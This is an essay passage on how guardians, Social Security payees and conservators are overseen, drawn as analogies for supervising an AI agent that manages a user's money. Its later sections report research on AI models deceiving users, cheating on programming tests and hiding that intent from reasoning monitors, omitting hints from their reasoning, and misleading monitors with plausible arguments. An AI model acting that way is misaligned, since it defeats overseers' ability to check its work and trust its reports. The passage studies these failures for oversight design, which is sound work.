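At her sentencing in January 2019, Parks said she had "never intended harm". Her office manager received 7 to 18 years and her husband 2 to 5, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* (2019). Repayment was doubtful because Parks had filed for bankruptcy in May 2016, halting the Woodrums' efforts to recover wards' money, and because most victims had died before the first indictment.

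### A lawyer before the hearing

In 2017 Nevada's legislature changed the law so that proposed wards no longer have to ask for a lawyer. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Nevada Legislature rewrites guardianship law to strengthen right to counsel* (2017) prints the new text. As soon as someone files a petition, the court must appoint a lawyer for the proposed ward, unless the proposed ward has or wants their own lawyer. In Clark County the lawyer comes from the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada, a nonprofit, and stays on the case after the court appoints a guardian.

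Most of this is paid for by a fee on documents recorded with the county, which the commission had proposed raising by $1.50 for this purpose. Some wards still pay for their own lawyers. A legal aid office may ask the court to appoint a private lawyer at the expense of a client who can afford one, and in counties without such an office, wards with enough money pay from their estates.

The lawyer argues for what the client wants, even if everyone else in the courtroom thinks it unwise. If the client cannot communicate, the lawyer protects the client's legal rights. Clark County had previously tried a small programme of guardians *ad litem*, who represent a ward's best interests, and judged it unsuccessful. Justice in Aging's *Program Spotlight* (2024) reports that relatives, guardians' lawyers and even judges frequently misunderstand the lawyer's role.

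A case in the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada's *Adult Guardianship Advocacy Program and Minor Guardianship Advocacy Program Year-End Report 2021* (2021) began much as the Norths' did. A hospital discharged an 81-year-old man, called Joe in the report, to a woman he did not know, who had ties to a group home. She petitioned to become his guardian and stated that she knew of no relatives. Joe gave his lawyer the telephone number of his daughter, who had been speaking to him regularly and wanted him to live with her. The judge denied the petition, and a court-ordered investigation then found that the woman had filed petitions for several other hospital patients. A judge could not have detected the false statement from the petition, but one conversation with Joe exposed it.

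The lawyers also read accountings and fee requests, looking for large cash withdrawals and unexplained payments. *How Lawyers Protect the Protected Person* (Kostrinsky, 2023) describes a guardianship that dated from 2002 and had changed guardians several times. A newly appointed lawyer read 20 years of filings and noticed that part of a $1 million malpractice settlement was unaccounted for. The missing part was an annuity that should have started paying in 2019, and the latest guardian had not known it existed. The lawyer got the payments started and the arrears paid.

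### Clark County's results

Bloomberg Government's *Guardians' Abuses Persist as One State's Easy Fix Goes Unmatched* (2023) reports that lawyers from the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada defeated 25% of guardianship petitions in 2021. The Center publishes different measures in different years, so its figures do not show a trend. The latest figures are in its *Adult Guardianship Advocacy Project Year-End Report 2025* (2025).

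| Period | Adult caseload | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to September 2018 | 907 cases opened, 146 closed | Guardianship denied or avoided in 40% of closed cases |
| 2021 | 2,848 clients | 25% of guardianship actions dismissed |
| 2022 | No figure | 28% of closed cases ended in denial, 18% in termination for cause |
| 2025 | 3,645 clients, 849 of them new | No figure |

In January 2023 the Center had 2,344 open adult cases and 563 involving minors. It employed 15 lawyers for the adult cases, four for the minors, four advocates and five legal assistants, on an annual budget of $3.2 million. That is about $1,100 per open case and about 156 cases for each lawyer handling adult cases.

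Percentages of closed cases exaggerate the lawyers' success, because a case closes quickly if they defeat the petition but may stay open until the ward dies if the court grants it. The 40% in the first year was about 58 of the 907 cases the Center had opened.

It is also unclear how many of these petitions would have failed without lawyers, because there is no control group and Nevada changed much else at around the same time. It licensed private guardians, spread the cases among three judges, required notice to relatives and set up a state compliance office. Judges could also appoint lawyers in older guardianships, but they did so where something already looked wrong, so those cases can't be fairly compared with the rest.

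There is no obvious sign that the lawyers deterred bad petitions. Clark County received about 66 new adult petitions a month in 2015 and about 65 a month in the programme's first year, though growth in the elderly population could have offset some deterrence.

Defeating a petition doesn't always prevent a theft. Bloomberg Government reports that the 2021 petitions were defeated mainly because the person didn't need a guardian, and many of the petitioners may have been honest. In the Center's 2025 example, two sisters sought control over their seriously ill brother because they disliked his care facility. He wanted to stay there and had already authorised his fiancée to make medical decisions for him. The lawyer protected his freedom to choose, but nobody had accused the sisters of stealing. Some defeats may even do harm by leaving a person who needs help without any.

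The programme recovers less money than it costs. Justice in Aging reports that in 2022 the programme won clients more than $858,000 in awards and spared them over $117,000 in charges, together less than a third of the following year's budget. Its main value is presumably that it helps people keep control of their own lives.

A lawyer would probably have helped the Norths, who objected from the start and had a daughter nearby. A lawyer would have had more trouble stopping Parks from overbilling wards who did need a guardian. Someone with 156 cases can read the accountings but is unlikely to compare many of them with bank statements.

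### Why other states have not followed

Asked why other states had not copied Nevada, Alice Liu McCoy, who runs New Mexico's Developmental Disabilities Council, told Bloomberg Government, "All of this stuff costs money." But the Center estimated in 2018 that its own lawyers would cost less than 30% of the $7.5 million a year that private lawyers would cost at $250 an hour.

Most states' laws already give proposed wards some right to a lawyer. An American Bar Association survey from December 2022 found that proposed wards were entitled to a lawyer or could ask for one in at least 25 states. In another 21, the rule was that courts "shall" appoint one, but often with conditions, such as "in appropriate cases" in Pennsylvania. Erica Wood, formerly of the association's commission on law and aging, calls this "an empty right" unless courts reliably appoint lawyers and the state pays when the proposed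 ward cannot afford one. Even then, the lawyer may act more as an investigator for the court than as the ward's advocate.

Rick Black, who campaigns for guardianship reform, blames the people who profit from the present system. He also points out that Nevada's files are open to the public, which let him examine many of them, while some other places seal theirs. Sealed files seem a plausible part of the explanation, since abuse that nobody can document creates little pressure to spend money. Interest has continued, and in 2025 a group from Colorado asked the Center how to copy its model.

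### An adviser for the user of an AI steward

The user of an AI steward could have a similar ally, human or AI, that checked the steward's work and was loyal only to the user. A human adviser would not share the steward's training but could not follow much of what a far more capable system did. An AI adviser might be able to follow it, but if it came from the same developer or had learned from much the same data, it might miss or excuse the same things. An AI adviser would also have more trouble meeting each of the conditions that made Nevada's lawyers useful: they arrived early, did not depend on the guardian or the estate for their pay, had a single duty and could see the file.

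Nevada courts usually appoint a lawyer before the guardian has any power, because the filing of a petition triggers the appointment. Nobody files a petition for an AI steward, and people will more likely hand over control one permission at a time, perhaps starting with the calendar and reaching the savings account years later. A regulator would have to choose another trigger for appointing the adviser, such as the first permission to move more than a set sum. Delay is risky because a steward that already manages a person's messages could filter what the adviser receives, much as Parks cut wards off from their families. If the supplier sells the steward and adviser as a package, the user gets the adviser only after choosing the steward, which is the decision that most needed questioning.

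The Center points out that a lawyer who is not paid from the estate gains nothing by dragging out a case. A company that supplied both the steward and the adviser would have a financial conflict, because it would lose a customer whenever the adviser recommended leaving. A small levy on every steward account could remove that conflict by funding independent advisers, as Nevada's recording fee funds lawyers. But an independent adviser might still run on a model rented from the steward's developer.

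It is difficult to give an AI adviser a single duty, because an instruction to serve only the user would come on top of its developer's training. Even an adviser that followed the instruction perfectly could fail. The Norths plainly objected to Parks, but a skilful AI steward might delight its users, partly by influencing what they know and want. An adviser that only argued for its client's wishes would then have nothing to object to. It would also need a duty to check the accounts of contented users, rather like the Nevada lawyer's duty to protect clients who cannot speak.

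Access to the file helps only if the file is accurate, and Parks's files often were not. The adviser would need records directly from the bank. An AI adviser could then read every transaction, which a lawyer with 156 cases cannot do. It should also be able to compare users' records, since the Woodrums saw Parks's pattern only once they had 39 cases. If privacy rules confined each adviser to one user's records, it would be as badly placed as the court was to see such a pattern.

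None of this helps if the adviser and steward miss the same things. Suppose a steward's own checks miss 10 of every 100 harmful transactions. An adviser that also misses a tenth, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the steward's, would let about one of those 10 through. A second copy of the steward's model might let nine through. The problem is worse if the steward is disloyal, because an adviser that reasons the same way may find its excuses convincing. Buying the adviser from another company should help, but how much is uncertain when developers train on similar data. Testers could measure the overlap by planting harmful transactions and counting how many both systems miss.

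Human lawyers also share blind spots with judges. In the case of the two sisters, the judge asked for a certificate to validate the brother's medical power of attorney. Neither the judge nor the brother's lawyer knew that a recent change in the law had made the certificate unnecessary. The lawyer discovered the change before the next hearing. The mistake did no lasting damage because the judge had postponed the decision instead of giving the sisters temporary control.

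The burden of proof also helps Nevada's lawyers. The petitioner has to show that a guardian is needed, so the lawyer does not have to show that the petitioner is a thief. A similar rule would help an adviser less capable than the steward, although experiments are needed to find out how well weaker overseers can judge stronger systems. The user would keep control by default, and the adviser would only have to show that the steward had not justified taking more of it. The rule would sometimes block a good plan because the steward could not explain it in terms the adviser understood.

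## Social Security's payees: self-reported accounts and hidden misuse

Parks wrote her own accountings, and the court mostly took her word for them. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) also relies on self-reports, but on a far larger scale. When it decides that someone cannot manage their retirement, disability or low-income benefits, it appoints a *representative payee* to receive the money for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), about 5.7 million payees handled $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in the 2024 fiscal year. About half of those people were children, and most payees were relatives.

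A payee controls only the benefits. An agency appoints the payee instead of a court, although a court-appointed guardian often serves as payee too. The payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, save what is left and keep records. Most payees receive no training and are not allowed to charge a fee.

### The yearly form

Until 2018 nearly every payee also had to fill in a yearly form. SSA printed the year's total benefits on it, and the payee divided that total between a few kinds of spending and savings. SSA told payees to keep their receipts for two years and not to send them in. According to the Social Security Advisory Board's *The Representative Payee Program* (2010), SSA accepted the figures if they added up to at least 90% of the printed total. A payee could therefore pass by splitting the printed total into plausible amounts.

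SSA approved some payees' reports even though they were implausible. For the National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007), a committee of experts examined forms for 100 beneficiaries who had received large back payments. SSA had approved one form on which a payee who received $26,102 claimed to have spent about $60,000. It also approved the forms of a payee who reported $13,000 in savings one year and then, on the next form, reported having had none the year before. A third payee left the front of the form blank and wrote on the back that the money went straight to the beneficiary, who handled it himself.

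One payee wrote that her father had received $70,687 and had given her at least $40,000 for her debts and a house, and another $17,000 to three relatives. The committee called this "patently a case of misuse", but nobody acted on what she wrote, and SSA's records did not list any payee in the sample as a misuser.

A payee can also fill in the form accurately and still hide abuse. For 34 years a Texas company sent men with intellectual disabilities to work in an Iowa poultry plant for about 40 cents an hour. The company was their employer, landlord and payee, and reportedly charged them all but $60 to $70 of their monthly income for room, board and "kind care". The Social Security Advisory Board points out that SSA's form was not designed to uncover this. The company could truthfully have reported spending the benefits on housing and food. A beneficiary's sister exposed the arrangement in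 2009 by asking questions.

### Why the official rate was so low

SSA told Congress that fewer than 0.01% of payees misused benefits. By law, misuse means spending the money on something other than the beneficiary's use and benefit. Unwise spending does not count if the beneficiary gets some benefit from it. Payees who mix the beneficiary's money with their own, or fail to report that the beneficiary is in jail, break the rules but commit misuse only if they spend the money on someone else.

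SSA's local staff told the committee that documenting even a clear case of misuse took at least 10 hours and that nobody encouraged them to do it. They often just replaced the payee and recorded that they had found a "more suitable" one, which left the old payee free to apply again at another office. The official misuse rate therefore depended heavily on how much paperwork staff were willing to do.

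SSA's records of misuse were also poor. The National Academies' *In-Depth Study of Misuse*, an appendix to the committee's report, counted 11,464 payees whom SSA had labelled as misusers since 1992, about 882 a year. Of these, 2,359 were still serving as payees in 2005, many of them mothers managing their own children's money. When the committee requested the files of 500 labelled payees, SSA staff decided that 26 of them had never been misusers.

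SSA's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, had occasionally audited random samples of about 250 payees, most recently 275 in 2005, and apparently never found any misuse. But a small random sample will often miss something rare. If a share *p* of payees misuse funds, the chance that a random sample of *n* payees contains no misusers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if 0.5% misuse funds, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no misusers is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

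| True rate of misuse | No misusers among 100 | No misusers among 275 | No misusers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 58% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 25% | 0.7% |

If 0.5% of payees were misusers, an auditor would need to sample about 600 payees to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none among 275 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 1.1%, which would have been nearly 60,000 payees across the programme.

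These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every misuser in the sample. An inspector who finds no misusers in one sample learns little about whether that is true, but one who keeps finding none has some reason to suspect the audits. At a misuse rate of 0.2%, four samples of 250 would all contain no misusers only 14% of the time.

### Looking where misuse was likely

The committee tried to find a group of payees in which misuse was common enough for a small team to detect. A survey firm had interviewed more than 5,000 payees for the committee, which scored each one on 15 yes-or-no traits from SSA's records. A payee got a point for each trait, such as being unrelated to the beneficiary, living elsewhere, being under 50, serving four or more people, having moved three times in two years, or having a felony conviction. Missing information counted as zero, so gaps in the records made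 some payees look safer than they were.

The committee picked out 288 high scorers but did not have the time or money to interview them all again, so it chose 99 in six states. Each received a certified letter, signed by an SSA official, that called the interview mandatory and listed the financial records to bring. A financial expert and a social scientist conducted each interview, and the committee then reviewed their findings.

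The National Research Council's committee could analyse only 76 cases. It found misuse in 16 and no misuse in 43. It classed the other 17 as uncertain, usually because the payee had few records or claimed large expenses that nobody could verify. The committee also broke the results down by type of payee.

| Type of payee | Misuse | Uncertain | No misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by a court as guardian or similar | 2 | 7 | 27 | 36 |
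| Runs a group home | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Other | 7 | 6 | 10 | 23 |
| All | 16 | 17 | 43 | 76 |

Some of the misuse was ordinary. One woman cared for three elderly people in her home and pooled their benefits to cover household expenses, including her own car. Another payee tracked the balance "in her head". A more organised family ran several group homes, refused direct deposit, charged very high rents and applied to different SSA offices although they lived close together. Two of the misusers had been appointed by courts. One was a lawyer whose records showed a $600 withdrawal from a beneficiary's account, apparently paid to himself. He said he took the money because the government would otherwise have taken it.

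Four of the 23 missing payees could not be found, although two of them had been interviewed three months earlier. The other 19 had received the letter and spoken to someone by telephone but still did not come. They may have had innocent reasons, since all the interviews were during working hours and some payees who did attend complained of losing pay. But this group also included many people with criminal records, and payees had learned that SSA rarely punished anyone for ignoring it; one called the agency a "toothless tiger". The confirmed misuse rate among the 99 would be 16% if none of the 23 misused funds and 39% if all of them did. If an overseer leaves missing reports out of the count, dishonest agents have a good reason not to file.

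### Did court supervision help?

The committee found misuse by 2 of the 36 court-appointed payees (6%) and 14 of the other 40 (35%). A gap that large is unlikely to be chance alone, and the interviews suggest a reason. Court-appointed payees tended to have well-organised records, and some did not know exactly what SSA required but knew that the court required more. Some lawyers said they accepted these appointments partly to stay on good terms with judges. The committee concluded that the courts were probably doing more than SSA to hold these payees to account.

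The comparison is still too weak to show that supervision caused the difference. Nobody assigned payees to court supervision at random, and lawyers with office staff differ from struggling carers in many other ways. The scoring made this worse because professional guardians can easily collect points for doing a normal job. They are usually unrelated to the beneficiary, live elsewhere and serve several people. A payee who scored highly because of a prison term and frequent moves may have been a greater risk to begin with.

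The uncertain cases could also change the result. If all seven uncertain court-appointed payees had misused funds and none of the 10 others had, the rates would be 25% and 35%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Good records help honest payees prove their honesty, but they also help a careful thief avoid being classed as "uncertain", as Parks's paperwork did for years.

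The 76 cases also don't give a misuse rate for all payees, as the committee itself warned. It reinterviewed no low scorers, so it could not measure how much misuse it missed by screening for suspicious traits, or even how well those traits separated misusers from other payees. It also left out mothers of child beneficiaries, who were more than half of all payees and the largest group of known misusers. In the report's summary, the committee nevertheless estimates that about 40,000 payees had many of the suspicious traits and that investigators would probably find 7,000 misusers among them, or about 0.2% of the payees it studied. The 0.2% figure is better read as a rough guess at what targeted audits would find than as the true rate of misuse.

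Targeting clearly made misuse easier to find, though. At the 21% rate in the reinterviews, a sample of 10 payees would include at least one misuser about 91% of the time. The inspector general later recommended using the traits the committee had identified, according to the Social Security Advisory Board, and SSA built risk profiles from them.

### What changed after the study

In the 2010 fiscal year the Social Security Administration conducted 2,423 reviews of payees and found 29 cases of misuse, or 1.2%. That was far above the old official rate, but the agency had not picked all these payees at random. Face-to-face checks remained rare. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Examining the Social Security Administration's Representative Payee Program* (2017) counted 2,590 face-to-face payee interviews in the 2016 fiscal year, in a programme with millions of payees.

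Congress changed the system in 2018 through a law that the Social Security Administration (SSA) summarises in *President Signs H.R. 4547, the Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries Act* (2018). The law provides at least $25 million a year nationwide for independent disability-rights organisations in each state to review payees on site. SSA selects payees for the regular reviews, partly by risk, and can now include relatives. Reviewers may talk to beneficiaries, visit their homes and examine the payee's financial records. The law also bars many people with serious convictions from serving as payees, requires a new criminal check at least every five years and makes SSA report misuse to Congress annually.

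The same law let SSA excuse spouses and parents who live with the beneficiary from the yearly form. This removed a check on the group with the most known misusers, but the loss was probably small because the form had caught so little misuse. A visitor can get information that doesn't come from the payee, for example by asking the beneficiary whether there is food in the house.

These reviews still depend on SSA, which must approve any corrective action. A later audit by SSA's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had generally complied with the law, with some exceptions. But Gillibrand and Wyden (2025), the senior Democrats on two Senate committees, wrote to the review organisations about reports of long delays at most of SSA's regional offices after staff cuts. One organisation said that a case of abuse or neglect needing immediate action had waited five months. The senators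 were asking for evidence, so their letter does not show how common such delays are.

The committee had also proposed giving payees debit cards linked to the beneficiary's account, so that the bank would record each purchase as it happened. It thought SSA might eventually replace the form with bank statements, an approach closer to Minnesota's audits of conservators' transactions.

### When an AI agent reports on itself

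An AI steward would probably send its user something like the payee's form, a summary it had written of its own actions. Testers can measure how often such claims are false by setting up tests where they already know the facts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test in which it removed the images from questions about charts. Its older model o3 still answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

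OpenAI also used an automated monitor to look for deception in the models' reasoning on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and reported rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. Like SSA's misuse rate, these figures include only what the check caught, so the lower rate could mean that GPT-5 deceived people less or that its deception was harder to spot. The missing-image test avoids that problem but covers only one narrow situation in which a model might deceive.

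Another approach is to train the model to admit what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. A second model scored the report only for honesty, and an admission did not lower the answer's score. This is rather like promising a payee that nothing admitted on the form will be used against them.

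In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is encouraging, but the figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit more than a fifth of its misconduct. The training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed.

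A deeper problem with a very capable steward is that whoever scores its confessions has to know what really happened. If the scorer cannot tell a prudent investment plan from a self-serving one, it will reward whichever confession sounds right, and training may teach the steward to write confessions that pass. An admission would still be worth investigating because it gives the overseer something specific to check, but a report of no wrongdoing would be little better evidence of good conduct than a payee's form with the right total.

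### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. This reasoning is more useful than a summary written afterwards because the model often needs it to do the work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by getting around the tests. A monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

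Models may leave things out even without that pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

The difficulty of the task may explain why these results differ. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a complicated plan is hard to carry through without writing some of it down. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) also suggests that models have trouble disguising their reasoning on demand. It tested whether models could solve problems while obeying a rule about how they reasoned, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning,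 compared with 61.9% for similar rules in its final answers. Reading a steward's reasoning might therefore expose an elaborate fraud but miss a slight, steady preference for funds that pay its developer a commission.

Reasoning that openly describes an action can still mislead a monitor about whether the action is justified. Mythos 5 argued that its target was simulated, and its arguments looked plainly bad only to investigators who already knew the target was real.

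Software can read far more reports than SSA's clerks could, but this helps only if the checker can recognise some of the harmful transactions. Suppose that 0.5% of a steward's transactions are harmful and a checker recognises one in ten of them. Under the sampling formula, a random sample of 100 transactions would turn up nothing 95% of the time. The checker would need a sample of about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of catching a harmful one, which a computer could check in an afternoon. If the steward has learned to write reports that this checker always accepts, checking more of them would not help, and the overseer would need the bank's records or a different checker.

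## Minnesota's audits of conservators' transactions

Conservators in Minnesota manage only money. Court auditors there check conservators' accountings against bank statements, which neither Clark County's court nor SSA's clerks routinely did. Cate Boyko ran the state's audit programme from its start in 2012 and later joined the National Center for State Courts. In her *Written Testimony to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2018), she called Minnesota the only state that made every conservator report each transaction through court software.

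The system began with a case of theft by a professional conservator. According to Boyko's 2016 *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, a county court found in 2005 that she had exploited her clients. After that court removed her, she kept working in other counties because the courts had no reliable way to warn each other. Prosecutors eventually charged her with stealing $68,000 from ten people.

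Ramsey County, which includes St Paul, responded with an online accounting program that cost about $40,000, according to *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019). The program did the arithmetic and rejected any account that did not balance. Until then, staff in some counties had checked receipts, while staff in others had used an adding machine to confirm that the totals matched. Minnesota made the program compulsory statewide in 2011 and replaced it with a better one, MyMNConservator, in 2014. Because a false account can still balance, as SSA's forms showed, the state also hired central auditors.

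### From transaction to hearing

A new conservator files an inventory within 60 days and then enters every item of income and spending during the year. Once the conservator submits the annual accounting, software sends it to a queue for either a full audit or a lighter review. For a full audit, the auditors ask the conservator in writing for bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices, receipts and tax returns. An auditor reconciles the accounting with these documents, checks earlier accountings and motor vehicle records, and considers whether the spending suited the ward. The auditor then sends a graded report to the court and the conservator, and the court should hold a hearing on any problems.

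Initially, the team audited every first accounting above $3,000 and then audited each account again every four years. The early audit also taught conservators what records to keep. Court staff could refer any other accounting that worried them. If the auditors found a problem in one of a professional conservator's cases, they could sample that person's other cases around the state, the kind of comparison that exposed April Parks.

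Conservators filed 5,575 accounts in 2015, covering about $909 million. Before 2011 the courts could not tell how much money they were overseeing. By late 2016 the programme had a manager, a half-time helpline worker and ten auditors, three of them part-time. An audit took eight hours on average, but a tidy account might take one hour and a complicated one more than 40. At eight hours each, a full audit of every account every year would have taken about 45,000 hours, the work of roughly 25 full-time auditors.

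Boyko gave senators the results for January to October 2016.

| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several accounting problems, but no concern that the ward had lost money | 23% |
| 4 | Concern about a loss, or improper loans, spending or mixing of funds | 12% |

Level 2 could include figures that the conservator had manipulated to make the account balance, so a balanced account was weak evidence even of careful bookkeeping. In 2017 the auditors added a fifth level for conservators who did not supply documents. Classifying them separately avoids the problem in the study of SSA's payees, where nobody could tell whether the people who missed their interviews were misusing money.

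### What the auditors found

Checking only the totals would have missed many of the serious problems. An elderly man with a brain injury, living in a nursing home, had apparently spent money at nail salons and women's clothes shops. Another nursing home resident, who had no driving licence, had paid for a truck with expensive accessories. Some conservators had left investment accounts off the inventory, and in other cases the ward's Social Security income had never reached the bank.

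A truthful accounting can include an improper purchase. The Star Tribune describes parents who bought a truck for the family's alpaca ranch with money belonging to their son, who has cerebral palsy. A bank statement could confirm the purchase, but someone still had to decide whom the truck was for. The parents pointed out that their son enjoyed spending time with the animals. The judge ordered them to repay $21,991.

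Some conservators invented invoices and receipts to make their own spending look like the ward's. One produced an invoice for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. They could do this because the auditors got their supporting documents from the conservators. A statement sent directly by the bank would be harder to fake, but it would show only who received the money and how much. For example, it could confirm that a builder was paid $6,000, but not that there was a new roof.

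The audits also missed things. In one case, auditors found only minor issues in the finances of a woman whose estate was worth more than $1 million. A judge later ordered a forensic audit during a family dispute, and it raised serious questions about a property transfer and $453,350 in gifts that the woman's daughter had helped her make. The daughter said her records would clear her. The first audit may have covered a different period, but its mild result did not guarantee that nothing was wrong.

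Audits also did not expose every professional conservator who stole. The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* describes Stephan Grisham, who admitted stealing $120,000 over two years to fund a gambling habit. The federal Department of Veterans Affairs had begun investigating how he managed a veteran's money, and lawyers and employees at his company reported him. The state's auditors later helped confirm the losses.

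A level 4 grade doesn't prove theft. Judges told the Star Tribune that conservators often had a good explanation and that most problems came from misunderstandings. The audits probably deterred some misconduct, since conservators sometimes paid money back soon after hearing that an audit was coming. One judge said he was seeing far fewer problems than before, though that is only his impression.

### Why the serious share varied

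The share of audits at level 4 depends on which audits are counted. The Minnesota Judicial Branch put it at nearly 14% in an early summary, the Star Tribune reported 10 to 15% in about 2016, and Boyko's figure for most of that year was 12%. The National Center for State Courts analysed two sets of audits, one from before this period and one from just after it, and found about 8% at level 4 in each.

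The fall from 12% to 8% is poor evidence that theft declined by a third. Part of the difference may come from the mix of cases, since a batch with many referrals from worried court staff should contain more trouble than a batch of routine first accountings. The first audits also reached conservators whom nobody had examined closely before, and some of them may since have improved their records or stopped taking money. The fifth level could have lowered the later figure slightly by removing conservators who would not cooperate. Auditors also had to judge what counted as a concern, although they met regularly to agree on standards.

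### A neural network and ten warning signs

The courts had too few auditors to examine every account in full each year, so they wanted software to pick out the risky ones. MyMNConservator already flagged some entries on the basis of anecdotes and expert opinion. Boyko told senators that these flags were one of the software's greatest benefits, but according to the 2019 guide, the auditors did not find them valuable and ignored them.

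The National Center for State Courts tried to derive better flags from the audits. Its researchers took 1,302 audits from MyMNConservator's first 17 months, about 8% of which had ended at level 4. They used nearly 300 data fields to build more than 60 variables that might predict a level 4 result, such as the number of times a conservator bought clothing. They then used statistical tests to cut these to 12.

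The researchers then trained neural networks, programs that learn a rule from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. They used half of the audits for training and held back the other 651 for testing. The best of the 12 networks they tried identified 42 of the 53 level 4 audits in the test half, or 79%. This figure is probably slightly too high, because they chose that network by its results on those same audits. A third set of audits, used only to test the chosen network, would have given a fairer estimate.

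The network's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises by flagging accounts at levels 1 to 3. The table uses invented false-alarm rates, the network's actual 42 catches and the average of eight hours per audit.

| Invented false-alarm rate | False alarms among 598 accounts | Share of flagged accounts at level 4 | Audit hours per level 4 case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 88% | 9 |
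| 5% | 30 | 58% | 14 |
| 20% | 120 | 26% | 31 |
| No network, all 651 audited | None | 8% | 98 |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, about three in every four flags would be mistaken, because there are 11 other accounts for each one at level 4. A court could not fairly remove a conservator because of such a flag, but it could sensibly audit the flagged accounts first. It would find each serious case in about a third of the time, though it would miss 11 of the 53.

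The courts needed rules that were easy to build into their software. The researchers therefore produced ten warning signs using decision trees, which split cases by a series of simple questions. One sign was more than 12 separate vehicle expenses in a year. Others concerned groceries, clothing, eating out, hobbies, conservators' fees, round-number transactions and the number of bank accounts. In November 2016, when the test on new accounts was just beginning, Boyko told senators that these signs "predictably identify" accounts that would end at level 4.

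Over the following year the auditors completed 680 more audits, and again about 8% were at level 4. Accounts at levels 2 and 3 had more warning signs than those at level 1, but level 4 accounts did not stand out. Boyko and colleagues reported that the average number of signs peaked at level 3. Boyko had told senators in 2018 that it was highest at level 4, but in both reports the gap was too small to be useful. The researchers advised against building the signs into Minnesota's software or any other state's.

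### Why the warning signs failed

Honest but disorganised conservators tend to end up at Level 3, so the warning signs seem to have detected untidy bookkeeping more than theft. The National Center for State Courts had made the same criticism of older lists of warning signs. A conservator who stole carefully and kept neat records would presumably look safer than a confused son who paid for petrol in cash.

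Boyko and colleagues blamed the data first. Conservators typed in their own transactions, made mistakes and used the categories differently. Some might enter Social Security income monthly, others quarterly or yearly. The ward's age was often missing. The original audits came from the months when everyone was learning the new system, and there were no earlier years for comparison. The researchers also mentioned their inexperience with such methods and the difficulty of turning a complex model into simple rules. They suggested comparing each account with its own past instead of with other people's accounts.

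All of this is plausible, and the network had two further problems. It had roughly 110 adjustable internal numbers but only about 55 level 4 cases to learn from, so it could easily have learned chance patterns in that sample. Its examples also came from the auditors' judgements. The auditors had learned from experience to look out for heavy shopping and frequent restaurant meals, and several of the ten signs matched those suspicions. If a conservator stole in a way the auditors did not notice, the account went into the data as a good one, so even better software that learned to imitate the auditors perfectly could still have missed that theft.

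The new audits tested the ten signs but not the network, which might have done better. Only court staff and auditors could see the flags in the software, so there is no reason to think the signs failed because conservators avoided triggering them.

### What judges did with the reports

At first, judges often made little use of the auditors' letters, and many were unsure what they were allowed to do. *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota* (Uekert, Pogach and colleagues, 2018) followed up 139 level 4 audits from June 2012 to November 2015, which had gone to 61 judges. Most of those judges saw only a few such reports in more than three years, and only two of the state's 87 counties had judges who specialized in these cases. The specialists thought the law gave them all the power they needed, but some of the other judges believed they could act only if a lawyer or another outsider brought the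 matter to court.

The researchers counted 31 cases of exploitation, defined as cases that led to criminal charges, a judge's finding of loss, an order to repay or an actual repayment. Judges acted on the audit in 28 of them and removed the conservator in 20. There were 18 repayments by order or settlement, totaling $555,952. The wards' estates had received 61% of that amount when the researchers collected their data, and surety bonds accounted for about half of the total.

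The other 108 cases may have included exploitation that nobody established. In 22 of them the ward died before the hearing or soon afterwards, and the court closed the case without finding a loss. In 11 the ward was alive but the court never scheduled a hearing, even though an auditor had compared the account with outside records and reported a concern.

Criminal charges were rare. Only one person in the sample faced charges under the state's exploitation law, and that case began when an employer discovered that a staff member was stealing. The Star Tribune describes another case in which auditors noticed that spending from a brain-injured man's account had risen 58% in a year. His daughter had to repay $24,746 and received two years' probation.

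### Why five pilot sites could not copy it

Minnesota shared its source code with Indiana, Iowa, New Mexico, Texas and Clark County in Nevada, but none of them could simply install it. Iowa used Linux, and adapting a program written for Microsoft systems would have taken more staff than the state could spare. Indiana had to rework definitions that did not match its guardianship law. New Mexico ran into a budget crisis when its oil and gas revenue fell, and Clark County would have had to change court rules before it could accept accountings online. Texas decided writing its own program would be easier.

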